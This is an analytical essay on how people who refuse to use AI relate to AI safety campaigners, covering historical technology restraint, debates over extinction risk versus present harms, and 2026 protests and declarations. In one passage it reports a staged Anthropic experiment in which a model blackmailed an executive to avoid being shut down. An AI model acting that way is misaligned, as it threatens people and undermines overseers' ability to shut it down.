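People who want to slow AI down have looked for encouraging precedents in history. Grace (2022) argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the world often holds back valuable technologies out of caution. Her examples, which she presents as guesses, include nuclear power, human cloning and some medical research. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection kills 500,000 people a year.

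Grace also rejects the charge of Luddism, in its popular sense of opposing progress. She argues that if advanced AI will probably destroy the world, leaving it out of a vision of the future is about as Luddite as leaving out radioactive toothpaste. This answers people who think all technology should be welcomed, but it depends on AI being that dangerous, which others doubt.

Her list supports the approach of safety campaigners more than that of people who abstain from AI, because regulators, scientists and lawmakers imposed most of the restraint she describes. Human cloning, for example, was restrained without a consumer boycott.

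AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023) summarises detailed studies of nuclear power, geoengineering (cooling the planet artificially) and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It finds that social norms can hold back a technology worth billions of dollars, especially when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have most influence early in a technology's development. It also suggests that refusing to use a technology could slow its development by giving companies fewer chances to learn from building it. Nuclear plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition around 1970 cut construction.

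If AI followed the same pattern, people who refused to use it would slow it down by depriving its developers of practice. AI Impacts is very unsure that AI would, because a company might develop a dangerous system with little public use. Its biggest doubt about its cases is that AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create. The benefits of nuclear power and geoengineering are spread across society, so no company had a trillion-dollar incentive to fight for them. Partial success might also help less with AI. Halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk of an accident, but a single AI system might endanger everyone.

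*Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) estimates how much protests raised the probability of past restrictions on technologies. The estimates are 30 to 50 percentage points for Europe's moratorium on GM crops, 10 to 30 for Germany's exit from nuclear power, and 5 to 25 for early national bans on chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

These are Harrison's own judgements rather than measurements. He spent only two to four hours on each case, apart from a longer study of GM food, and says he had taken part in AI protests.

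The choice of cases is a bigger problem than the time spent on them. Harrison looked for technologies that people had restrained and protests that might have helped. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists technologies that somebody held back. Suppose ten out of 200 movements against new technologies succeeded. A researcher who studied those ten and the ten most famous failures would find a success rate of 50%, even though the true rate was 5%.

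Famous cases can also make refusal look less successful than it was. People remember the Luddites because they lost dramatically, but few have heard of the Somerset spinners who kept the spinning jenny out for a decade. If opposition stops a product before anyone sells it, there may be no movement to remember. A better test would take every technology that met organised opposition in a certain period and count the results. It would have to include forgotten disputes, such as the one in the 1970s when American consumer groups fought supermarket barcode scanners because shops wanted to stop putting prices on individual items.

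### Does AI meet the conditions?

A chatbot is easy to see and so fairly easy to refuse. AI inside a search engine, a bank's fraud checks or an office program is harder to notice, like the GM soya in a chicken's feed. Most British adults already doubt that they could avoid AI, so a mass refusal would probably need labels first. Campaigners against GM food had ingredient labels, required by European law, that shoppers could act on. Deezer labels AI-generated songs in a similar way, but a loan decision can't be labelled like a product in a shop.

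It is harder to find a substitute for AI than for GM food, which offered shoppers almost nothing. Many people find AI useful and would have to give something up to abstain from it. Harrison points out that a halt to training more powerful models wouldn't take away the ones people already have, so the public would lose much less from a pause than from abstention.

Refusal can work even when the buyers are businesses, as many of AI's are. In the GM case, the buyers who mattered most were supermarkets. They gave way because their customers cared, could see the ingredient on a label and would have noticed if a rival dropped it first. Replacing it was also cheap. Bandcamp was in much the same position when it banned AI-generated music. An insurance company that uses AI to sort claims faces less of this pressure, since its customers never see the software and may like the lower premiums.

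An insurer that gave up AI out of conscience would also face the honest hosier's problem, because competitors with lower costs could undercut it. Private refusal is weakest in markets like this. A law or an industry-wide agreement would protect the insurer, but the refusers would still have to win a political campaign to get one.

Harrison doubted in 2023 that boycotts could stop AI development, partly because the companies weren't aiming for quick profits. OpenAI had lost $540 million the year before while developing ChatGPT. It has since become much more commercial, with more customers to lose and future shareholders to reassure, so a boycott may now more easily embarrass it into behaving better. But Harrison's other two reasons for doubting that boycotts could stop AI development still apply: AI has too many uses for a boycott to cover, and many people use it for free.

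Refusal by experts looks more promising, because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of leading researchers, but others can still take the work they refuse. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse military drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract, and the Pentagon gave the work to other companies. The physicists of the 1980s had the same problem. Like them, AI researchers may do more by telling lawmakers why they refuse than by leaving their jobs.

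Political conditions have become harder for opponents of AI in at least one respect. Harrison thought in 2023 that the AI industry was probably lobbying less than biotechnology companies had in the 1990s, and noted that American biotechnology firms spent over $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003. Transformer reported that the pro-AI fund Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Opponents of AI also have fewer places to win than opponents of GM food did. One European country could keep a crop out of its fields, but if an American state restricted the training of powerful models, a company might simply move to Texas. Towns that turn away data centres have power closer to that of Leicester's guardians, though the company can still build elsewhere.

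## Where do refusers and AI safety campaigners agree and disagree?

Refusers and safety campaigners mostly agree that AI companies are reckless and that governments should restrain them. They disagree mainly about AI's capabilities. Many prominent refusers think the companies exaggerate what AI can do, while safety campaigners fear that it will soon be too capable for anyone to control.

The table compares safety campaigners with two of the best-known critics of AI hype, Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, who host a podcast that ridicules the industry's claims.

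| Question | Bender and Hanna | Safety campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is AI? | Much less than companies say; Bender thinks superintelligence will never exist | Already powerful; superintelligence may be only years away |
| Which harms matter most? | Surveillance, deepfakes, lost jobs, copied work | Loss of human control, human extinction |
| Is it right to use today's tools? | Not chatbots; some other automation can be acceptable | Usually |
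| What should governments do? | Regulate how companies use data and labour | Test powerful models, pause development or ban superintelligence |

Many refusers don't fit the middle column. Andrea Bartz and Gary Marcus, for instance, share some of the safety campaigners' fears. An illustrator who objects to having her pictures copied doesn't need a view on superintelligence, because her complaint doesn't depend on how capable the next model is.

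### Is superintelligence a sales pitch?

In KQED's *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender calls doomerism "another kind of AI hype". She argues that people who expect AI to solve every problem and people who expect it to kill everyone both describe it as immensely powerful, imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome. Either story could persuade an investor that the technology is extremely valuable.

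Timnit Gebru, who founded the research institute where Hanna works, also thinks the companies profit from such talk. Tafani (2026), in *when you talk about these systems as conscious*, shares a Guardian column in which Gebru says companies push the idea of superintelligence or consciousness, and people who call the systems conscious are "doing marketing for these companies". She points out that OpenAI first presented itself as a nonprofit that would save people from such machines, and that Anthropic presents itself as a benevolent safety company.

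The critics also worry about who gets the blame. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) respond to clips from a panel on AI's existential threat that Senator Bernie Sanders hosted the week before. Their guest, the policy researcher Nathalie Maréchal, complains that the panel put the danger in an imaginary future being and so let off the people who build, sell and profit from AI. For example, if a hospital's software sends a sick man home, the managers who bought it can avoid blame by saying "the AI made a mistake".

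Safety campaigners have a good answer to the charge that they treat superintelligence as inevitable. Anyone who asks for a ban on it must think it can be prevented, or the ban would be pointless. Bender tells people to reject the claim that AI's future is already decided, and anyone who campaigns for a pause has to agree with her on this point.

Some of the people who warn about AI have acted against their financial interests. *AI 2027* is a scenario in which one of the two endings is human extinction. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, resigned from OpenAI in 2024, although Hanna later told KQED that he works there. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, even though he expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth. More recently, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government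 to help them pace AI progress. A request to slow down seems unlikely to be advertising, though employees who own shares aren't neutral and strict rules can protect a leading company from newcomers.

A claim can be good marketing and still be true. A drug company profits from telling doctors that its painkiller is strong, and that strength can also kill people. The AI companies' motives are a reason to check their claims about AI, and by late 2026 there was much more evidence to check them against.

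### What AI could do by late 2026

On Sanders's panel, David Krueger, the computer scientist who wants a broad anti-AI coalition, said that leading AI companies already used AI to write almost all of their code and were trying to automate their research too. Hanna dismissed the claim and asked for evidence. She also objected to judging AI by benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. One of Anthropic's models had scored 93.9% on the coding test SWE-bench, but Hanna doubted that the test reflected real work, and Bender suspected that the model had seen the problems in training. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI had said in February that the test had lost its value, partly for that reason.

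Unsolved mathematical problems are a better test, because there is no existing answer to leak. In October 2026 OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In episode notes for *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000*, Bender and Hanna had earlier pointed to experts who accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its mathematical results, and to a mathematician who said it was trying to take credit for his work. Even if such complaints are fair, a proof that passes the check is correct.

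Krueger's claim about research has also held up. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argued that sceptics should grow more confident, because after 60 years AI had still not begun to improve itself. That was a reasonable argument, but the same reasoning now favours the other side. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research.

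*"The AI Con" Con*, a hostile review of Bender and Hanna's book *The AI Con*, says their picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020. That criticism is right about coding and mathematics. The review also notes that they admit to not using the technology. This matters little when they write about surveillance, but it is a real handicap when they judge what a chatbot can do.

High capability doesn't prove that AI will escape human control. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute told Sanders's audience about an experiment in which a model blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Bender called this "interactive fiction", and Anthropic had indeed invented the company, the executive and his affair. Like a crash test, a staged experiment can still show what happens in a given situation, but not how often that situation occurs.

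Bender also describes *AI 2027* and similar documents as bad fan fiction, in *AI Doomerist Fandoms and Why We Call it Fan Fiction* (2025). A scenario with dates and characters is a story, and readers may find it more convincing than its assumptions justify. But *AI 2027* also makes predictions that people can compare with events, and the speed-up in AI research is one of them.

### Which harms come first?

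*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, describes a US Senate forum in late 2023 at which Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will destroy humanity. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna say such numbers rest on fantasy, and contrast them with what happened to Robert Williams. In January 2020 Detroit police arrested him in front of his young daughters because face-matching software had wrongly linked him to a theft. Three years later Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, spent eleven hours in custody after a similar mistake, even though the thief in the video was visibly not pregnant.

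People can think these arrests were wrong without believing in superintelligence, and safety campaigners generally don't defend them. The dispute is over whether talk of extinction draws attention away from people like Williams and Woodruff. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI was already causing harm. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied by asking why we shouldn't care about both. A voter can easily do that, but a senator has limited time. By Bender's own account, though, Schumer devoted only one of his nine AI forums entirely to doom.

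The best test of the distraction argument so far is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read about present harms or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

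Participants then rated catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how capable AI was of causing each. In the second, they separately rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used it. They didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms:

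- In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms.
- In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for distraction, but it narrowly missed statistical significance once the researchers allowed for the number of hypotheses they were testing.
- In the third, which had 4,800 participants, the drop didn't reappear.

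In the third experiment, people rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes, regardless of which headlines they had read. They thought both kinds of harm would matter about equally if they happened.

The experiments make it unlikely that a few alarming stories cause readers to stop caring about biased software or lost jobs. They can't show what happens after years of such stories. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that they also leave open whether talk of extinction affects what institutions fund, discuss and regulate. A foundation that moves a grant from face recognition to superintelligence could harm people like Williams without changing any reader's opinion. The participants also came from Prolific, where another study found few non-users, so the results are weak evidence about refusers.

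The evidence on institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction argument largely unsupported because attention to immediate harms has held steady, and in some cases grown, alongside talk of existential risk. But attention to immediate harms might have grown faster if existential risk had not competed for it.

Public opinion is closer to the refusers' priorities. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people, in which existential risk came last among their worries about AI. They were more concerned that AI would replace human relationships or take jobs. According to *Survey reveals chasm between public and expert views of AI*, people in the five countries surveyed expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Many safety campaigners, by contrast, expect AI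 to help someone start a pandemic.

People can rank a risk last and still care about it and want it regulated. Concern about AI in general may also have grown since Seismic's survey. According to GZERO Media (2026), just over a third of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration.

Seismic campaigns on AI, so it has an interest in how people read its poll. Two of its staff co-wrote *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which argues that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long.

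### Using the tools

Bender told KQED that she sees no reasonable use for chatbots like ChatGPT. She objects to the harm they do to workers and the environment, and to what people lose by consulting them. Someone who searches the web for a medical problem might compare a hospital's page with a celebrity doctor's, or find a forum of people with the same illness, while a chatbot blends such sources into one answer. She objects less to automatic transcription, provided that the people who made the tool had decent working conditions and the user checks the result. Her position is close to that of the illustrator who rejects image generators but transcribes her interviews by machine.

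Unlike refusers, some safety campaigners are optimistic about AI apart from the risk of superintelligence. One person who joined a London march held by the campaign group PauseAI and other groups in February 2026 expects superintelligence to kill everyone and wants AI companies to stop making their models smarter. The marcher is otherwise "pretty bullish on AI progress" and thinks it will be good for humanity overall. They call the complaint about water use "dumb", but think deepfakes and job losses are worth taking seriously.

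AI safety campaigners who dismiss concerns about AI's water use are right that a single chatbot question uses little water. They are wrong to dismiss the concern when a data centre is in a dry district, where its water use can matter. Campaigners can use today's chatbots without contradicting themselves, because they object to future machines.

Many safety researchers use AI tools every day, partly because their work requires it. Finding out whether a model will lie under pressure, for example, means testing it in those conditions, often thousands of times. AI also helps with the programming and reading that fill much of a researcher's day, and safety research would fall further behind if only the people building more powerful models had that help. Regular use also shows researchers what the systems can do, which is useful when they brief ministers.

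Bender refuses to do this kind of testing. A business professor wanted critics to try as hard as possible to make AI work, and she replies in *Resistance Isn't Denialism* (2026) that it isn't her job to do the companies' beta testing or set up tests that help them prove their products useful. Safety researchers do help the companies, since a company that learns of a flaw can fix it and advertise the improvement. But their testing also lets them warn the public about flaws that could hurt people.

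Safety-minded people disagree about the separate question of whether to pay AI companies. Marcus's safety case for boycotting generative AI applies to them directly, but the usual reply is that the sums are tiny. A safety organisation that buys 50 subscriptions at $200 a month pays $120,000 a year, or about one part in 200,000 of OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of February 2026. If the tools let those 50 people do the work of 55, the value of the extra research probably outweighs the harm from the payments.

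That reply is fairly convincing for a researcher who needs the most capable models, but less so for a campaigner who mainly wants help with emails. The campaigner could use a free account, download a model, or give the same amount to a safety charity, though the donation wouldn't undo his payment. Researchers can avoid paying by using free credits from an AI company, but those who depend on the credits may hesitate to publish something that embarrasses the company.

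### What should governments do?

Bender wants to help shape rules on data and labour that would "bring these companies to heel". Safety campaigners want limits on the most capable systems, and some want them urgently. NPR's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* reports that Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks time is running out to stop superhuman AI. *AI 185 Preference Cascade* notes that Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced an outright ban on superintelligence in Congress.

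Some rules would serve both groups. If companies had to license their training data, writers would get paid and very large models would become more expensive to build. A limit on new data centres would protect a town's water supply and restrict the computing power available for training. Other rules would help only one side. A ban on superintelligence would not have prevented the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, whom police misidentified using face recognition. A ban on police face recognition might have, but it wouldn't slow AI development at OpenAI.

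Sanders compared the problem to nuclear weapons and called for an international treaty. Bender objects that nuclear treaties were promises about what governments themselves would do, whereas an AI treaty would require governments to promise to control private companies. But governments have made such promises before. The 1987 Montreal Protocol cut production of ozone-damaging chemicals made by private companies, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opens private plants to inspection. Checking for secret training runs might be harder, but the involvement of private companies doesn't make a treaty impossible.

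Tegmark told the panel that 95% of Americans oppose an uncontrolled race to superintelligence, and Hanna asked what polling he meant. He probably meant a 2025 survey by his own institute, in which 5% supported fast development without regulation. If so, his 95% includes people who weren't sure.

### Do non-users want stricter rules?

People who don't use AI are more likely to think it dangerous. *What the UK Thinks About AI* (Gilbert and Zandermann, 2025) reports a survey for the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank that wants Britain to adopt AI faster. Among 1,868 working UK adults, 56% of those who hadn't used generative AI in the past year saw it as a risk to society, compared with 26% of those who used it at work every week.

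People who don't use AI don't necessarily want stricter rules for it. A non-user who fears for her job may prefer retraining to a pause, and a weekly user may want compulsory testing because he has seen the tool make mistakes. Pollsters usually break down support for regulation by age or party rather than by AI use, so there is little direct evidence on whether non-users favour regulation or a pause more than users do.

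Even the gap in perceived risk doesn't show that using AI makes people less afraid of it. As with anxious young non-users in the United States, the worry may have come before the non-use. Something else could also explain both. People in insecure jobs, for instance, may have less access to AI and more reason to fear it.

Gilbert and Zandermann partly addressed this problem by adjusting for age, gender, education, income, occupation and ethnicity. Weekly users were still 20% more likely than others to see AI as an opportunity for society. But the researchers couldn't adjust for differences the survey didn't measure, such as a bad experience with an earlier employer's software, and they accept that the relationship may be circular. A better test would be to give a random half of a group of non-users free access to AI and ask the whole group for their views some months later. It would still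 miss principled refusers, who would decline to take part.

Support for regulation is too widespread to come only from non-users. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if those rules slowed AI development. Pew's figures for 2024 and 2026 suggest that about 59% of American adults didn't use chatbots at the time. Even if all of them wanted such rules, the remaining 21 percentage points must have come from the 41% who did use chatbots, so at least half of users (21/41) wanted the rules.

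## When have refusers and safety campaigners acted together?

Safety campaigners and campaigners against AI's immediate harms have marched together in London, called a walkout in the United States and signed the same declarations. Some people who refuse AI on principle probably took part, but the organisers made demands of companies and governments and didn't ask anyone to give up AI.

### The London march of February 2026

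On 28 February 2026 protesters marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Google. The main organisers were PauseAI, which has campaigned since 2023 to pause the development of more powerful AI, and a newer group called Pull the Plug. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Harry Atkinson, who had edited stories for films, and Frieda Lurken, who had helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025.

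The marchers had very different complaints. Three picture-book authors and illustrators came together, and one had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician wanted the government to license legitimate uses of AI and allow no others. Callum Burns-Curd, who has a master's degree in computational intelligence, doubted that current models could cause a catastrophe but feared that later ones might end humanity. Many people mentioned data centres and their water use.

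The speakers were just as varied. PauseAI's leaders talked about extinction and autonomous weapons. Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, talked about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI.

About 300 people probably marched, though estimates of the turnout range from 100 to "thousands". PauseAI (2026) gives a figure of more than 300, and Transformer gives 300 as the peak. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by a safety-minded marcher, also guesses 300, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between 200 and 500. Pull the Plug's figure of 500 covers the whole day, including a discussion afterwards, so it could also be right if some people came for only part of the day.

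The other two estimates are less useful. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, mentions a group of 100 at the opening rally, but more people may have joined later. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer for the group wrote that she had marched with "thousands of other people". No other account gives a number close to that, and it is almost certainly wrong.

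Three hundred people is a tiny protest by London's standards, but PauseAI had attracted only a few dozen the previous summer.

### Two demands and one slogan

The two groups used different demands to recruit marchers. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a "pause in principle". This means promising to back a pause if every other company and country paused at the same time and independent auditors verified it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had already said he would. The promise is easy to make because a chief executive who agrees doesn't have to change anything until all the others agree too. PauseAI sees it as the first step towards a treaty.

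Pull the Plug's *March Against The Machines* (2026), the sign-up form for the same event, called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. In these assemblies, ordinary people hear from experts and then decide what should happen. The form does not mention a pause or extinction.

A person could support both demands, but they might conflict later, because PauseAI wants a pause and Pull the Plug wants an assembly to make a binding decision. The assembly might hear all the evidence and vote for stricter rules on data centres and on faces in police databases, but no pause. PauseAI's supporters would then have helped to create a binding decision against their main demand.

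The groups also jointly demanded that AI "be made safe, and democratically controlled by the public", and listed their separate demands underneath, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). The joint wording is very close to PauseAI's usual description of its own aim, to make the development of the most powerful AI "safe and democratically controlled", and may have come from there. Pull the Plug had little reason to object, since democratic control was its main goal.

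The joint demand left out much of what had brought people to the march, including payment for the illustrators whose pictures companies had copied and limits on data centres. It also didn't call for people to stop using AI tools. The march's name, "March Against the Machines", sounds more hostile to the technology than its demands were. Both Pull the Plug and PauseAI used that name, though one of PauseAI's invitations was titled "AI Safety March".

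### What the marchers thought of each other

After the march, people sat in small groups in a church hall and discussed their fears about AI. At one table, three people worried mostly about extinction and three mostly about other things. Everyone at another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps like WhatsApp. People who refuse AI on principle would welcome that change, but it would not address fears about superintelligence.

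The day ended with a sociable discussion, but it wasn't a citizens' assembly in the usual sense. Organisers normally choose an assembly's members by lottery so that they resemble the population, and people who have just marched against AI companies are not a representative group.

Two marchers later published opposite complaints. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* complained that the speeches amounted to a general left-wing protest against big technology companies, with extinction pushed into the background. Its author would consider joining another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held with a group the author disliked. *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, by the blogger sayyesdono, complained of too much "doomer" talk and too much praise for AI as a transformative technology, and called this "the worst possible popular front".

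They heard the same speeches, so each probably noticed the parts they disliked. Their complaints also match the wider disagreement between safety campaigners and critics of AI hype. Any coalition would struggle to address the blogger's objection, because PauseAI can't warn about superintelligence without saying AI may become extremely powerful.

Lurken told Transformer that there were "good points on both sides" and that nobody had to choose between them. But the marcher who feared extinction didn't want to support the other side's message just by being there.

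### Separate marches in late 2026

PauseAI had far more supporters by the autumn. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might kill everyone within a few years. Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's campaign within days. Joseph Miller, PauseAI's British director, recalled that only two people had attended its first British protest in 2023.

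Miller asks much less of people than abstainers do. At a protest outside Downing Street on 15 September, he said his request was easier to meet than those of climate campaigners, who ask people to use less energy: "We are just asking not to develop the next generation of AI."

London then had two marches within two weeks.

| | 28 February | 21 November | 5 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers | PauseAI, Pull the Plug and smaller groups | PauseAI | Pull the Plug, with Extinction Rebellion by one account |
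| Route | OpenAI to Google, through King's Cross | BBC to Downing Street | BBC to Downing Street |
| Turnout | About 300 | Hundreds, or about 1,000 | Hundreds |
| Main demand | AI that is safe and under democratic control | A halt to advanced AI until it is safe | Regulation and democratic oversight |

*İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*, a report by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, puts turnout at the November march in the hundreds. Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, gives a figure of about 1,000, which seems to come from PauseAI. If that figure is right, PauseAI alone attracted about three times as many people as it had with its partners in February.

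The December march had a different crowd. Royle (2026), in *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech*, reports that 35 people came by coach from north Devon, where the company XLinks wants to build a huge data centre near Great Torrington. Cheryl, a farmer and councillor in the group, feared that the centre would need billions of litres of water in a dry year. XLinks says its cooling system won't drain local supplies. Another speaker opposed a data centre planned for the old Truman Brewery in east London, partly because the area badly needs housing. Green Christian's *March Against The Machines* (2026) invited people of faith, citing AI's spiritual and environmental effects.

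The two marches suggest that the groups had drifted apart, but they don't show that the groups had quarrelled. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations and individuals concerned about the impacts of AI", which would include PauseAI. Some of the December placards read "Stop AI before it stops us", so people who feared losing control of AI may have marched then too.

The best evidence of distance between the two groups is the form in Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. People could join a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc, but there was no AI safety bloc, so a PauseAI member would have had to tick "other". The accompanying text covers surveillance, misinformation, copyright and the environment, but doesn't mention extinction or a pause. But Pull the Plug's February invitation hadn't mentioned them either. Its message had hardly changed, and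 there was a separate march for PauseAI's demands.

One likely reason for the separate marches is that PauseAI could now draw a respectable crowd on its own. PauseAI UK had also tried to keep the two groups distinct in February, with its own sign-up page and demands. Marching alone let its speakers concentrate on advanced AI. However, the groups could not show the government their combined numbers, though holding two marches gave journalists two occasions to write about AI.

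Pull the Plug also moved ahead with its stated plan to set up a citizens' assembly on AI if the government wouldn't. After the December march, it held a meeting to discuss the results of what it called Britain's first major citizens' assembly on the subject.

### The American walkout

The most varied coalition was the one behind the National Walkout to Freeze AI, which a group called Irreplaceable planned for 20 October 2026. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists 18 partner organisations:

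- climate and environmental groups, including the Sunrise Movement and Food & Water Watch;
- youth groups such as Gen-Z for Change and Voters of Tomorrow;
- the union National Nurses United;
- the consumer group Public Citizen;
- women's and immigrants' groups, including Women's March and Make the Road States;
- groups focused on dangerous AI, such as Stop the AI Race and Evitable.

This was close to the "broad anti-AI coalition" that David Krueger, the founder of Evitable, had hoped to build. The nurses' union had its own reasons to join. Its members had protested in San Francisco in 2024 against hospital software that they feared would override nurses' judgement. Nurses with that complaint want a say over the software on their wards, whether or not they have an opinion on superintelligence.

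Irreplaceable dealt with the differences by combining everyone's grievances in one appeal. It refused to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives" for AI profits. It also quoted AI company staff on the danger of extinction, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10%. It accused the same companies of stealing work, destroying jobs and damaging the climate. Critics such as Emily Bender reject extinction arguments of this kind because they rely on the companies' own account of how powerful their products will be.

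"Freeze AI Now" is also less precise than PauseAI's demand. A safety campaigner could take it to mean a halt to training more powerful models, and a resident of a town with a planned data centre, a halt to construction. The ambiguity makes it easier to sign, but a politician who agreed to a freeze could satisfy one partner and disappoint another.

The slogan comes from the campaign for a nuclear freeze. About a million people rallied in New York on 12 June 1982, and Irreplaceable credits them with making Washington and Moscow back away from nuclear war. But the freeze resolution that the House of Representatives passed in 1983 wasn't binding, President Reagan never accepted a freeze, and the United States began placing new missiles in Europe that November. The two governments did agree to scrap a whole class of missiles in 1987, and some historians think the protests had pushed Reagan towards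 negotiation.

A walkout is a stronger form of protest than a Saturday march, since people who leave work may lose pay or annoy their employer. But taking part doesn't require abstaining from AI, and a student who left her lecture to demand a freeze could still use ChatGPT that evening. The partner list shows which organisations supported the walkout, but not how many nurses left a ward. Shortly before the day, Irreplaceable was still confirming the sites.

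### Two declarations

Signing a declaration takes less effort than marching, so declarations attract more famous people. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* reported more than 800 signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, also signed.

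Artists signed too, but the best-known ones aren't refusers. The musician will.i.am founded FYI, a company that builds AI into its app for creative people. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt argued in a 2023 newspaper article that AI companies should pay the people whose work they train on. Axios names no trade unions among the signatories.

The statement's only demand was a ban on superintelligence, so it was easy to understand. An illustrator could sign it without giving anything up, but she would gain little, because the ban wouldn't affect the image generator that copied her pictures.

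The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 combined a call for a ban on superintelligence with demands about concentrated power, children, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility for harm. More groups can find their own priority in such a long document, but it is harder to tell from a signature which demands the signer will work for. A teacher who signs because of chatbots aimed at children, for example, may never lobby for the ban.

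### How PauseAI treats its allies

PauseAI accepts people who want a pause for any reason. Its British branch expects many of them to care more about losing their jobs or about autonomous weapons than about extinction. It takes these worries seriously and also sees them as a way to lead people to worry about extinction. The branch stays out of party politics, and it thinks the name PauseAI makes it hard for the group to drop its main demand to please a partner.

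This openness follows from PauseAI's view of politics. It argues that experts have already made a clear case and written detailed proposals, but that politicians see no group of voters who care about existential risk. At a conference it held in the European Parliament, one member told the organisers that he or she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. If lack of public support is the obstacle, a hundred extra marchers who mainly dislike data centres help only when politicians believe that they also want a pause.

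The policy also admits refusers and enthusiasts on equal terms. Huck profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student at Leicester who suspended her degree to volunteer for PauseAI because she thinks AI could cause human extinction within two years. She had hoped to extend human life, and she still sees potential in AI. A principled refuser could protest alongside her and agree with her about the next generation of AI while disagreeing with her about current AI.

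### How many of them abstain?

None of the marchers Transformer quoted in London said they abstained from AI. Several thought most people didn't need it and used it for frivolous things, such as making memes, but that isn't evidence that these marchers never use it themselves.

Most of the other evidence suggests that the protesters weren't abstaining from AI. Pull the Plug's *Let People Control AI* (2026) describes the group as neither against technology nor "anti-AI". The group's spokesperson said in February that AI sometimes "does boring tasks for us". The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a creative worker who relies on technology for her job, thought that many people in the crowd "weren't rejecting AI". She based this on conversations, and her estimate of the crowd's size is a reason to be careful with her other impressions. But most of the people a reporter had interviewed at the San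 Francisco protest against OpenAI that March used AI regularly.

She also argued, in comments published by Extinction Rebellion UK, that people "can't shop their way out" of the problem, because all the big AI companies have military deals and none depends on anyone's subscription. The second claim goes too far, because although no single customer matters, subscriptions bring in a large part of OpenAI's revenue. In Hirschman's terms, she was recommending voice (speaking up) over exit (leaving). On the day of the London march, Americans were deleting ChatGPT in unusual numbers, but the marchers Transformer asked about OpenAI's Pentagon deal hadn't been following it.

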